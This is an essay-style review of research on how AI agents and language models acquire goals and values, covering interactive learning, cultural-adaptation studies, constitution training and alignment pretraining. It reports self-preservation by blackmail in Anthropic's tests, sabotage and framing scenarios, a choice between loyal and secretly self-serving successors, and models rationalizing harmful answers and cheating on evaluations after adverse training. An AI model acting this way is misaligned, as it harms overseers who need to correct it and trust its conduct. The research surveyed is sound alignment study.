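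LMA3 shows that a contingent response doesn't have to come from someone who learned by interacting. Its relabeller responds to what the agent has just done, much as the girl's mother does, but it learned about kitchens largely by passive absorption. LMA3's weak point is that ChatGPT judges success, so the agent's reward depends on its reading of the record rather than on whether the potato is actually in slices in the simulated kitchen. If ChatGPT misread the record, the agent would practise the mistake. IMAGINE's judge, by contrast, had learned from a partner whose descriptions were always accurate.

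LMA3 also relies on a language model's idea of an interesting goal resembling a person's. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested this with a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. Players received no payment for learning the recipes and no warning that a test would follow. The 175 human players gradually explored the potions, each in their own way. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either found one recipe that worked and kept brewing it, or did surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model also varied much less than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students taking part in a study, helped only a little.

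The models are from 2025, and choosing a potion for oneself is a different task from suggesting goals to an agent in a kitchen. LMA3's generator was also told to build on what the agent could already do, which would make it less likely to keep proposing the same dish. Still, if models choose from a narrower range than people do, an agent partnered with a model would learn a narrower culture than the one described in the model's training text.

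### When the agent is the language model

In later systems, the language model is part of the agent rather than its partner. *HERAKLES* (2025) partly keeps the older design. A language model chooses among a growing set of skills, a second component carries them out, and both continue to learn. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes several systems that rely more on prompting, including Voyager, which explores the game Minecraft by following a curriculum that a language model generates along the way. Voyager saves the code for each skill that works so that it can reuse it later.

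*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tasks and keeps a memory between them. The paper notes that the agent's choices are still limited by its implementation and its system prompt (the standing instructions it starts with), even when the prompt is as open-ended as "maximize your long-term creative impact". *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) used an even looser instruction, "do what you want", and found three patterns of behaviour. The pattern depended on the model and tended to stay the same from run to run.

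Agents built on language models get their goals almost entirely from what the models learned in training. IMAGINE had no goals until somebody described what it had done, whereas these agents start with many human goals and only have to pick one. An agent that follows stable tendencies when nobody has set it a task meets part of the definition of an internalized goal. But the instruction to do as it likes is still a prompt, and many of its tendencies may come from post-training.

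The position paper *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning* (2026) accepts that pretraining has solved the problem of giving an agent its initial knowledge. But it argues, citing Vygotsky, that an agent should acquire its inner dialogue by internalizing real disputes with other agents, in which it has to negotiate, criticize and repair misunderstandings. The next two experiments test smaller versions of this idea.

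### Lessons about invented aliens

To test whether a language model learns better from a teacher, researchers need a subject the model hasn't already read about. Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Pedagogy*, invented alien species, each with its own diet, habitat and body. One copy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the full classification and taught it to another copy. The pupil then played a version of Twenty Questions in which it had to identify one of eight species by asking yes-or-no questions about features.

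In the *top-down* monologue, the teacher explained the general categories before giving examples, and the pupil said nothing. In another version, the teacher explained and the pupil could ask questions. In a third, the pupil asked questions and got truthful answers, but the teacher didn't explain how the classification was organized. Another copy of GPT-4o played with the full classification in its prompt and no teaching.

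| How the player learned about the aliens | Average number of questions needed |
|---|---|
| Top-down monologue | 5.15 |
| Explanation plus the pupil's own questions | 5.30 |
| Full classification in the prompt, no teaching | 7 |
| The pupil's own questions only | 12.80 |

The differences from the untaught player were statistically significant for all three kinds of teaching shown here. Patania and colleagues also tried seven other kinds, including a monologue that began with particular species and lessons in which the teacher asked the questions, but none made a significant difference. They conclude that dialogue with a teacher can help a model more than direct access to the information. One kind of dialogue did, but the pupil that only listened did at least as well. The pupil that had to learn everything by asking did far worse, perhaps because it didn't know which categories to ask about,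 and the lessons were short.

No pupil can have learned more about the aliens than the full classification contained, so the advantage of good teaching must lie in how it arranged the information. A clear textbook might have the same advantage. Every lesson became a text, because the pupil's weights didn't change and it played the game with the lesson in its prompt. The experiment lacked a control in which a third copy of GPT-4o read the transcript of another pupil's conversation. If that copy played as well as the pupil who had asked the questions, taking part in the conversation would have mattered only as a way of producing a good transcript.

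All the scores were well short of perfect play, since three questions are enough to identify one of eight species if each question halves the remaining candidates. The untaught player's score of 7 probably reflects GPT-4o's poor use of a list more than the difficulty of learning about the aliens. The pupils also learned only facts, such as what each species eats, and a learner can know such facts without acquiring any goal related to them.

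### Learning how to use a teacher

Patania and colleagues changed only their pupil's prompt. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, changed a model's weights, aiming to make it better at being taught. Psychologists use the term *social meta-learning* for how children learn to learn from other people.

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned mathematics problems into conversations. A student model tries to solve a problem, and a teacher model comments on each attempt. The teacher has the correct answer, which the student cannot see. They have up to four turns. The student gets a reward only if it reaches a correct solution, and a quicker solution earns more. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the student's behavior in the successful conversations relative to the others.

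This training made the student, a version of Google's Gemma 3, better at using comments. In tests it kept improving over ten turns, although it had practised with only four. Practice on mathematics also made it better at using feedback on computer programs, and vice versa. A second model practised by answering alone, with four times as many attempts per problem to make up for the shorter exchanges. It did as well as the student on the first try but fell further behind as the conversation went on.

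Cook and colleagues also compared taking part in conversations with learning from records of them. They collected conversations that had ended in success and trained the student to reproduce its own side. They tested all the models on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. On the mathematics problems, the untrained model solved 62.7%, the model that had practised alone by reinforcement 63.7%, the model trained on records 67.1%, and the model that had practised in conversation 69.9%. Training on records therefore produced over half the gain of live practice. The rest of the gain may not be due to participation itself, because reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from conversations that fail, and the records contained only successes. The records were also unusual because an earlier version of the same model had taken part in the conversations.

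A stronger teacher made little difference in training, so a partner no more able than the student was enough, as long as it knew the answer and the student didn't. This doesn't quite fit the picture of a child learning from a more capable adult.

Through conversation alone, the student was slow to learn that asking for that information was useful. Cook and colleagues therefore showed it what the teacher knew, had it write a helpful question, and inserted the question into a conversation as if the student had asked it without that knowledge. The student learned to ask questions from these edited conversations and kept asking them during live practice. When it later faced problems with missing information, it was over five times as likely to ask for clarification as before any of the training.

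Asking before answering is a standard for how to pursue an aim, so it is closer to a cultural goal than an alien's diet is. The student also asked first on a kind of problem it had not practised, without being told to. But it was rewarded for correct answers, and each problem had one. Cook and colleagues leave subjective tasks, and conversations in which the other person's aims change, for future work. Judging whether a guest wants to be asked three times is a subjective task, and the guest's aims can change during the conversation.

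Kovač and colleagues built the SocialAI School, a set of small grid worlds where an agent meets scripted characters, to study such skills one at a time. In one test, an agent that has learned to follow a gesture such as pointing in one setting has to find out whether it means the same in another. In a test of *role reversal*, the agent learns one part of a joint task and then has to take over the other, as the girl does when she takes over her mother's half of the exchange. A third set of tests varies how much help the agent gets while learning, which is scaffolding in Bruner's sense. Kovač and colleagues say that most research on groups of artificial agents looks at how a new culture emerges, whereas their agents have to enter an existing one, as children do. In the School, researchers can separately control several of the variables that a parent and a book mix together, but the characters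 can only follow their scripts.

### Visits to simulated hosts

Of these experiments, the closest to the girl at the door is in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, from November 2026. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen wrote 1,264 social situations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, using customs that people from those cultures had described. A language model plays a local person. The learner, a smaller language model, tries to get something from this person and can succeed only by following the relevant customs, which the local person must not explain. After a short conversation, a judge gives the learner a "social reputation" score of 1 if it followed every relevant custom, 0 if it followed only some, and −1 if it committed a blunder.

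Liu and colleagues compared several ways of learning from this, and a *reflective memory* worked best. After each conversation, the learner reviews the transcript and the change in its score, then writes down the custom it infers, such as presenting a business card with both hands. Before the next similar conversation, a search program adds the most relevant notes to the learner's instructions. All six learners did significantly better with these notes. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, raised its average score from 0.13 to 0.34, while the larger of the two Llama models improved only from −0.13 to −0.03. A version that updated its memory at every turn did worse, perhaps because it recorded momentary confusion as a custom.

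Most of the improvement came between the first visit and the second, and a third visit often added nothing. Over five visits, Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.35. Because each visit repeated the same situation, some of this gain may have come from remembering what had gone wrong with that host. In new situations, the notes helped less, with gains of 0.12 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

Another test reversed or altered 15 real customs, for example by requiring learners to pay special respect to children instead of seniors. The local people had no nationality or name that could serve as a clue. Gemma's average score rose from −0.42 to −0.03. This is the study's best evidence that the learner gained something from the exchanges themselves, since pretraining would have suggested the opposite. But the test included few situations, and the learner ended up only about neutral.

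The model's weights stayed the same and only its file of notes changed, so deleting the file would undo the whole gain over the comparison condition, which is the same model without notes. Vygotsky's knots in handkerchiefs were also external reminders. On the definition used here, the customs aren't internalized, because the learner needs to see its notes before each conversation, even though it wrote them itself. The instructions also tell the learner to follow its notes and improve its reputation. A model that did both would be responding to outside pressure, like the girl who offers tea while her mother is in the hall.

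Knowing a custom also did not guarantee that a model would act on it. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each model's notes were to the customs behind the situations. The two Gemma models' notes were about equally close, but the larger model scored 0.34 with its notes and the smaller only 0.16. The two Qwen models' notes were also about equally close, and their scores hardly differed. The models in the taarof study also knew more than they acted on. In both studies, the result depended partly on how well the model could apply a custom it knew.

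The researchers did not give any learner another learner's notes or the guide to customs they had used to build the situations. A learner with a good guidebook might have scored higher on its first visit than Gemma did on its fifth. If so, reading a guidebook would be a faster way to learn customs than repeated visits, although no guidebook existed for the altered customs.

### An agent that can die

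The learners described so far lose only points when they are rude. On the enactive view, a speaker must have something at stake. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent that does. Their Embodied Mortal Agent has a simulated body that starts with 350 units of health. Its health can fall but never rise, damage makes it more fragile, and the agent dies permanently when its health reaches zero.

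In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style. The agent can refuse in silence, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and propose protection as a fair exchange. Speaking lowers the agent's health a little, and answering lowers it more. The partner then either protects the agent from the wear and tear of that encounter or doesn't. The agent chooses only among these options, and a fixed program supplies the sentences.

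The agent records every encounter and uses the record to estimate how likely each kind of reply is to lead to protection, given the style of the request and the partner who made it. It then uses a model of its own body, supplied by its designers, to convert these probabilities into expected remaining life, and generally picks the reply with the longest.

In a small example of learning a local custom by taking part, agents had 60 encounters in one of two societies. In the first, partners tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an appeal, or a businesslike request with an exchange. In the second, partners tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an exchange, or a businesslike request with an appeal. The agents had no preference at the start, but by the end each group had learned its own society's convention and applied it to strangers. Shuffling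 the record so that the styles of the requests no longer matched their consequences largely removed the convention.

The agents could also learn the habits of an individual. A grown agent gradually changed its replies over 20 meetings with a partner whose habits were the reverse of what the agent's society had taught it. An agent that couldn't learn from that partner went on treating it like everyone else. Learning about the individual added more than three rounds to the agent's life. Few experiments with artificial agents vary whether a relationship lasts.

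Chen and Chen then tested the effect of mortality. They copied each of 400 grown agents into three versions with the same history. In the mortal version, damage carried over from one encounter to the next. In the *round-reset* version, the agent suffered the same damage but regained its health before the next encounter, while its record and learning continued. In the third version, the agent's health never changed. Agents in the second and third versions aimed for a score that rewarded protection and subtracted the cost of speaking.

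Agents whose health was restored, or never changed, followed their society's convention for which words went with which request about as closely as agents whose damage was permanent. The right reply raised the chance of protection by about 0.3 in all three versions, but only the mortal agents entered the next encounter in better condition because of it. Their choices also depended slightly more on how close they were to death (a difference of about 0.016 on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap). This is unsurprising, because the other agents pursued a score that left out health. The comparison changes the agents' aim as well as the permanence of the damage, so it can't show the effect of permanence alone.

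Chen and Chen conclude that their agent has "synthetic linguistic agency", which they define as having a body, taking part in language and being at risk, all within one continuing life. They acknowledge that the agent's partners follow scripts, its body is a single declining number, and the experiments used one configuration and no human participants. They also accept that an organism that produces its own norms would meet a stronger standard.

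The mortal agent's stake in the exchange was built in. Its designers wrote the rule that makes a longer life better and supplied the model of its body that it uses to value each reply. The agent itself learned how to get protection from others. A built-in stake alone doesn't disqualify it as a learner of a culture's goals, since babies don't learn to be hungry from their mothers either, and Deci and Ryan regard the basic needs as innate. But children then come to care about things that no innate need covers, such as whether a neighbour has had enough tea. The mortal agent has no way to do this. It proposes a fair exchange when fairness is rewarded, and would stop if its partners stopped rewarding it. In self-determination theory this is external regulation, with survival as the reward.

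### Partners made of text

The table shows which background variables each experiment changed, who or what the partner was, and where the learner stored what it learned.

| | What the researchers varied | Partner | Where the learning is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Contingent response: how often the partner described the agent's actions, and how fully | Hand-written program | The agent's networks |
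| LMA3 | None of the variables; only the examples guiding the descriptions | ChatGPT | The agent's learned behaviour |
| Patania and colleagues | Whether the learner acts, by listening or asking questions | GPT-4o with the full classification | The prompt |
| Cook and colleagues | Contingent response and the learner's own action: practising in conversation, alone or from records | Language model that knows the answer | The weights |
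| SocialAI School | Amount of help, shared situation, role | Scripted characters | Depends on the agent |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether lessons carry over between visits, and when the learner records them | Gemma 4 31B playing a local person | A file of notes |
| Chen and Chen | Whether consequences last, and whether the agent learns about individual partners | Scripted partners | A record of encounters |

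The experiment by Cook and colleagues comes closest to comparing text with interaction, but the two routes overlapped considerably in it. LMA3 and the visits to simulated hosts, two of the experiments that involved the most culture, did not compare the routes.

Each partner is a product of text or code, which is an advantage for some purposes. If a language model teaches one pupil through interaction and writes a textbook for another, it has the same knowledge both times, so any difference between the pupils must come from the form of the teaching. With a human teacher, researchers could never be sure that the book contained everything she knew.

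But a simulated partner can't show what a person would add to the written record. Suppose Iranian families have a way of telling a sincere refusal from a polite one that nobody has written down. A child could learn it by watching guests, but a language model playing a guest wouldn't have learned it from text. A learner could visit that simulated guest a thousand times, and score higher each week, without learning to tell when a guest really doesn't want more tea.

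## Experiments that teach values to language models

Companies that build language models write down the values they want the models to have, train on that text, and also score what the models do, rather than relying on conversations with simulated hosts.

### One value in two formats

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that a good host stops offering food once a guest has a serious reason to refuse. To teach this through document training, the developer might have another model write a column for an imaginary hotel magazine about an AI concierge in Shiraz. When a guest mentions stomach surgery and refuses rice, the concierge sends it away without offering again, because the offer was meant to make the guest comfortable. The model in training learns to predict every word of the column, including incidental details such as the description of the lobby.

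For chat-format training, the developer might write an exchange in which a woman says her uncle has refused rice since his operation and asks whether to offer it again. The assistant advises her not to and explains why. The model usually learns to predict only the assistant's words.

The column is about somebody else, whereas the chat puts the model in the role it will later play, but neither is live interaction. Reinforcement learning comes closer, although the uncle would still be imaginary. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it had trained in, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

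Anthropic has used Claude's constitution both to guide an AI judge and to teach Claude directly. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short rules for an AI judge that chose between two answers. Anthropic took the rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version is addressed to Claude and relies more on broad values and good judgement than on rigid rules.

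Claude Opus 4.5 has evidently learned a long document about its values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got the model to recite the document even though it was not in the model's instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and later published the constitution in full, at over 35,000 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Askell and colleagues warn, though, that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

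### Good examples and good reasons

Anthropic's main study of how to close that gap began with tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. In one scenario, an AI that handles a firm's email learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it, and finds messages showing that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, threatened to expose the engineer in up to 96% of runs of such tests, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

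Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer technical account *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in the models' later training. Nearly all the safety training for that generation consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk. When it could act, it apparently fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

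They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very like those in the tests. This reduced the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers changed how the assistant in the examples explained itself. While generating the answers, they instructed it, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI, to be open about its uncertainty, and to object to unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training and trained the model only on the answers. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also discussed its values and obligations. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

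Reasons may help because an action on its own fits many rules. A host who doesn't offer rice a second time might be following a rule about rice, obeying the guest or trying to look after the guest. Someone who copies him without knowing which won't know what to do when a guest refuses a coat in the snow. But the experiment changed more than the reasons, because the extra instructions also asked for honesty and deference to people. The better answers therefore expressed better values as well as explaining them.

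In the most efficient examples, the *difficult advice* set, the assistant advised a user who faced a temptation, rather than facing one itself. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. One user, in charge of security for a power grid, wanted to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without waiting for a person's approval. The assistant declined to name a threshold, suggested faster ways to get approval and asked what had gone wrong in an earlier blackout. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The boy in the back seat similarly learns about hospitality by hearing people talk about dinners that he isn't giving.

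Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, and another copy of Claude rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Misconduct was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rewritten answers. It only learned to predict them, and never received the changes as corrections to its own drafts, as a pupil would from a teacher.

Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations very different from its training much more often than Opus 4.5 did. The models in the experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, whereas later models' pretraining data could have included descriptions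 of it.

Anthropic was also studying its own models, with training data and tests it had designed. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same unfinished models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details they haven't documented may matter. Studies of openly available models are therefore important, even when they are smaller.

### Reading about oneself

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. They had Claude write material resembling pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some of it was critical of the constitution or indifferent to it. Documents that imitated web text, or that discussed the constitution freely, as a student might discuss their country's constitution, worked better than those that prescribed how Claude should behave. Collins would probably expect talk about a practice to teach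 more than a statement of its rules.

One study compared training on documents with training on chat more fairly than most studies do. It turned each document into an exchange in which someone asked a question and the assistant answered with the document's content, so both groups of models got nearly the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

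Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and that chats mainly teach it how to use those facts. A chat in which the assistant states something the model has never read elsewhere may even teach it that assistants make things up. If this explanation is right, the format matters because of the model's earlier training, much as toddlers learn better from recordings once they are used to interactive programmes.

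Kutasov and colleagues added fictional stories about AIs that behave well to the documents. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration showed the AI setting boundaries, dealing with self-criticism or staying calm. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers then trained several versions of a smaller model further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better remained better, which shows that the gains survive further training with a similar aim. The researchers don't claim that their methods would protect a model from training that rewards cheating.

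The stories may have changed the model's expectations of AIs more than its goals. *New Dawn* seems to have had a similar effect on Rwandan listeners, who changed their sense of how people behave but kept many of their beliefs. Unlike those listeners, though, the model is also one of the characters in the stories.

### What Claude thinks and what the model thinks

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model could memorize the constitution without internalizing it. Their main evidence against this is that models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. The blackmail scenario doesn't appear in the constitution, so these models applied something they had learned to a new situation, which is part of internalizing a goal.

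But the models were also trained on different amounts of text. A model trained on 300 million tokens would probably recall more and behave better than one trained on 30 million, even if recall had no effect on behavior. Students who spend more hours in a kitchen know more recipes and burn themselves less often, but learning recipes doesn't prevent burns.

Two other findings suggest that the values belonged to a character called Claude, and that the model was only partly that character. After the constitution training, models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Adding good example conversations didn't close the gap, and Claude Opus 4.5 had it too. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI in the scenario. It misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but much more often under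 other names. This model hadn't been trained on the constitution, so the test can't show whether that training would have made the name matter less.

The model could be compared to a new receptionist who can explain exactly how the hotel's staff treat a late guest, but who gives a different answer when asked what she thinks herself, and who is ruder on an evening when she has left her name badge at home. Her manager would conclude that she had learned the job well but hadn't made its standards her own. The comparison may be too harsh on the model, since asking "what does Claude think" also invites it to repeat a document, which could partly explain why its answers differ. The effect of the name is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the model's conduct.

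Experiments with invented characters show how a language model can learn to link a value to a character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on about 1,000 documents describing a character named Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither trait. The researchers then trained them on questions and answers that had only the playful style, and the models also began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Models trained on the same questions and answers without the documents did not.

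Each character's second trait, which nobody had trained, appeared in 23 to 93% of answers across three characters and both models. When the researchers instead trained one of the models on similar traits, such as a liking for eagles where the character liked owls, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. Just instructing that model to show the character's first trait brought out the second about half the time.

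This supports Kutasov and colleagues' expectation that if documents give a full picture of Claude, training on a few of its traits will bring out the rest. For a similar reason, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends that a constitution describe who the model is. "I am risk-averse" describes a character trait, whereas a rule of the form "whenever X, I do Y" covers only one situation.

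A boy who admires a singer may copy the singer's haircut and later start smoking because the singer smokes. People get goals this way, and some of those goals turn out well. But the boy hasn't considered whether smoking is a good idea, and Ducky's dislike of friendship has nothing to do with explaining science. A model that takes on a trait because it comes with the character has generalized impressively, but it hasn't thought about the trait at all.

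### Kindness to animals, before and after

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) is a useful check on Anthropic's results because it used an open model and studied compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training mostly doesn't address. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on either documents or questions and answers that favoured concern for animals. They gave it 26 questions on subjects such as spraying crops or collecting an imaginary deep-sea creature called the Klyr. Another model judged whether each answer took the animals into account, for example by mentioning harm that wasn't in the question.

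| | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, which mostly disappeared after 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction-following and entirely after 5,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say in their abstract that the advantage disappears, but in their conclusion they describe document training as more robust, which is true only of the middle row.

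The first row isn't a fair test of format either. The model that read documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about animals, about 27 times the other model's 0.19 million, partly because the documents were longer and partly because chat-format training counted only the assistant's words. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say they compared two complete procedures. Kutasov and colleagues kept the content the same and found a much smaller advantage on open-ended questions like these.

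In the last row, the model trained on questions and answers scored higher on concern for animals after it was also trained on thousands of unrelated examples. It probably just got better at answering questions, which would mean the scores measure skill as well as concern.

The study offers better evidence that a value can spread beyond the subject of the documents that teach it. In one experiment, a model trained on documents that never mentioned people showed more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training.

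The documents' reasons for kindness are less encouraging. They reported, with made-up statistics, that caring for animals leads to better harvests and more efficient projects, but they didn't argue that animals matter. In one invented memo, a park in Singapore reduces the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. A reader could conclude that kindness is worthwhile because it is useful, and would then have reason to give it up wherever it wasn't. The goal is also poorly grounded, in the sense used here, because the text describes successes that never happened and the model has no animals to check the text against.

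### Putting good behaviour into the corpus

Anthropic and the animal researchers added documents to models that had already been trained on most of their text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so they could control nearly all the training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two others on the ordinary text plus documents that made up about 1% of the total. One model's added documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations. The other's showed AIs behaving well in such situations and explained why they had rejected the alternative. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor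 that serves its developers or one secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the rates after ordinary post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
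| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text and misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The 9% in the last row is limited evidence that models learn values by reading, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents on well-behaved AIs for each scenario in the first column, which made those questions easy for a model that had read them. The second column is stronger evidence, since nobody wrote documents for those scenarios and the rate still fell to 6%. However, all the scenarios concern the risks that AI safety researchers write about, and the models hardly differed on a test of broad personality traits such as openness.

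Choosing between two described actions is also very different from carrying one out. These models were too small for tests that require using tools and carrying out a plan, so the result covers only which action they choose as the one an AI would take. A person who had read 2,800 descriptions of honest bookkeepers could pass such a test without ever having had a chance to steal.

The documents worked almost as well when they were added only in the last 1% of the training before post-training, which took a tenth as much synthetic text. Without the instruction, the post-trained model chose badly 15% of the time, against 13% for the model trained on the documents throughout. This is evidence against a close analogy with childhood, and against Collins's view that values have to come early, at least for this kind of learning. But the models had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens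 by then, so the result doesn't show what a learner needs before any lesson can work.

The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned a lot about. But models that were given the bad examples late ended up worse than the baseline.

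Tice and colleagues found that fiction with admirable AIs, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, worked much worse than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Stories did help in Anthropic's experiments, perhaps because its models were more capable, its stories were better, or its stories described the characters' inner deliberation. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

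OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work in March 2026. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the models went on to learn reasoning, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) is less discouraging about whether effects last. It compares a model that learned a behaviour from chat alone with one that had also read documents first. After further training on unrelated material, both lost some of the behaviour, but the one that had read documents lost less. The comparison used a single run for each model.

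### When training rewards the opposite

People usually find out how much they care about a value when they have to give something up for it. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A document called the Charter says that jobs should go to qualified crews based partly on how little work they have had that year. The Charter doesn't include price as a factor, and the alternative to following it is to hire the cheapest crew.

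Researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the Charter, and then on 8,192 example assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. Either motive could explain these examples, just as more than one motive could explain why a host doesn't offer more rice. When the researchers made the motives conflict, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. A model that had instead read about profit-seeking dispatchers before seeing the same examples chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is good evidence that reasons matter, because it shows that reading can determine what a learner takes an example to illustrate.

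Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. It had also become more sensitive to price, abandoning the Charter more readily as the fair choice became more expensive. But in conversation it knew and endorsed the Charter about as much as before.

Descriptions didn't replace examples, either. When the example assignments illustrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses, reading about the Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. Kutasov and colleagues also found that teaching principles and examples together worked best. If reasons matter more than examples, it is because they tell the learner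 how to extend an example, so they help much less when there are no examples.

A few examples of selfish dispatching might get into training data by accident. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) directly rewarded a model for breaking its rules. They first gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm, to be honest and never to cheat on an evaluation. They trained the model on it with all three methods, starting with documents, then example conversations, then reinforcement learning in which a judge scored how well the model kept to the constitution. After this training, the model followed its constitution more closely in several tests.

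The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 rounds of training, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%, while the models with a constitution had reached 60%. After 120 rounds, they were about level with the original. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay didn't come from that rule. Showing the models the constitution again didn't restore their refusals.

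The models' reasoning is more revealing than the rates. When the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, a homemade knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Training on a constitution had taught the models to consider their rules, but under pressure they interpreted those rules more narrowly. Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents in 2026 in which agents broke rules they knew, and suggest that training that works against a model's values might be one factor.

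A person with an autonomous goal may revise it, so change alone doesn't show that the models had never adopted the rule. Someone who decides that a rule against weapons is too strict can say so and give reasons that would also apply to the next case. These models kept stating the rule but treated each request as an exception. Training rewarded whatever led to a harmful answer, including arguments for an exception.

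Some values lasted better. After the models had learned to cheat on programming tasks, they still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple written tasks unlike the ones where cheating had been rewarded. They also mostly kept a preference for six particular cheeses that the constitution had told them to prefer. But nobody had rewarded them for liking other cheeses, so keeping this preference doesn't show that they approved of it.

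Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the constitution. One stated the rules without reasons, one said they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from a commitment to American interests. The version made little difference to how often the models gave in or how they excused it. This counts against the claim that giving reasons makes values more robust. An earlier study by Li and colleagues had supported that claim, and Deci and colleagues' work with students suggests that it holds for people. But loyalty to a country is an odd reason for not helping to make a weapon, and the researchers trained only one model on each version.

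The models did learn the reasons they had read. Before the opposing training, the researchers asked them to explain their preferences. The model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with the patriotic version cited benefits to America. To endorse a value, a model would also have to be able to recognize a bad reason, and none of these experiments gave a model one to see whether it would object.

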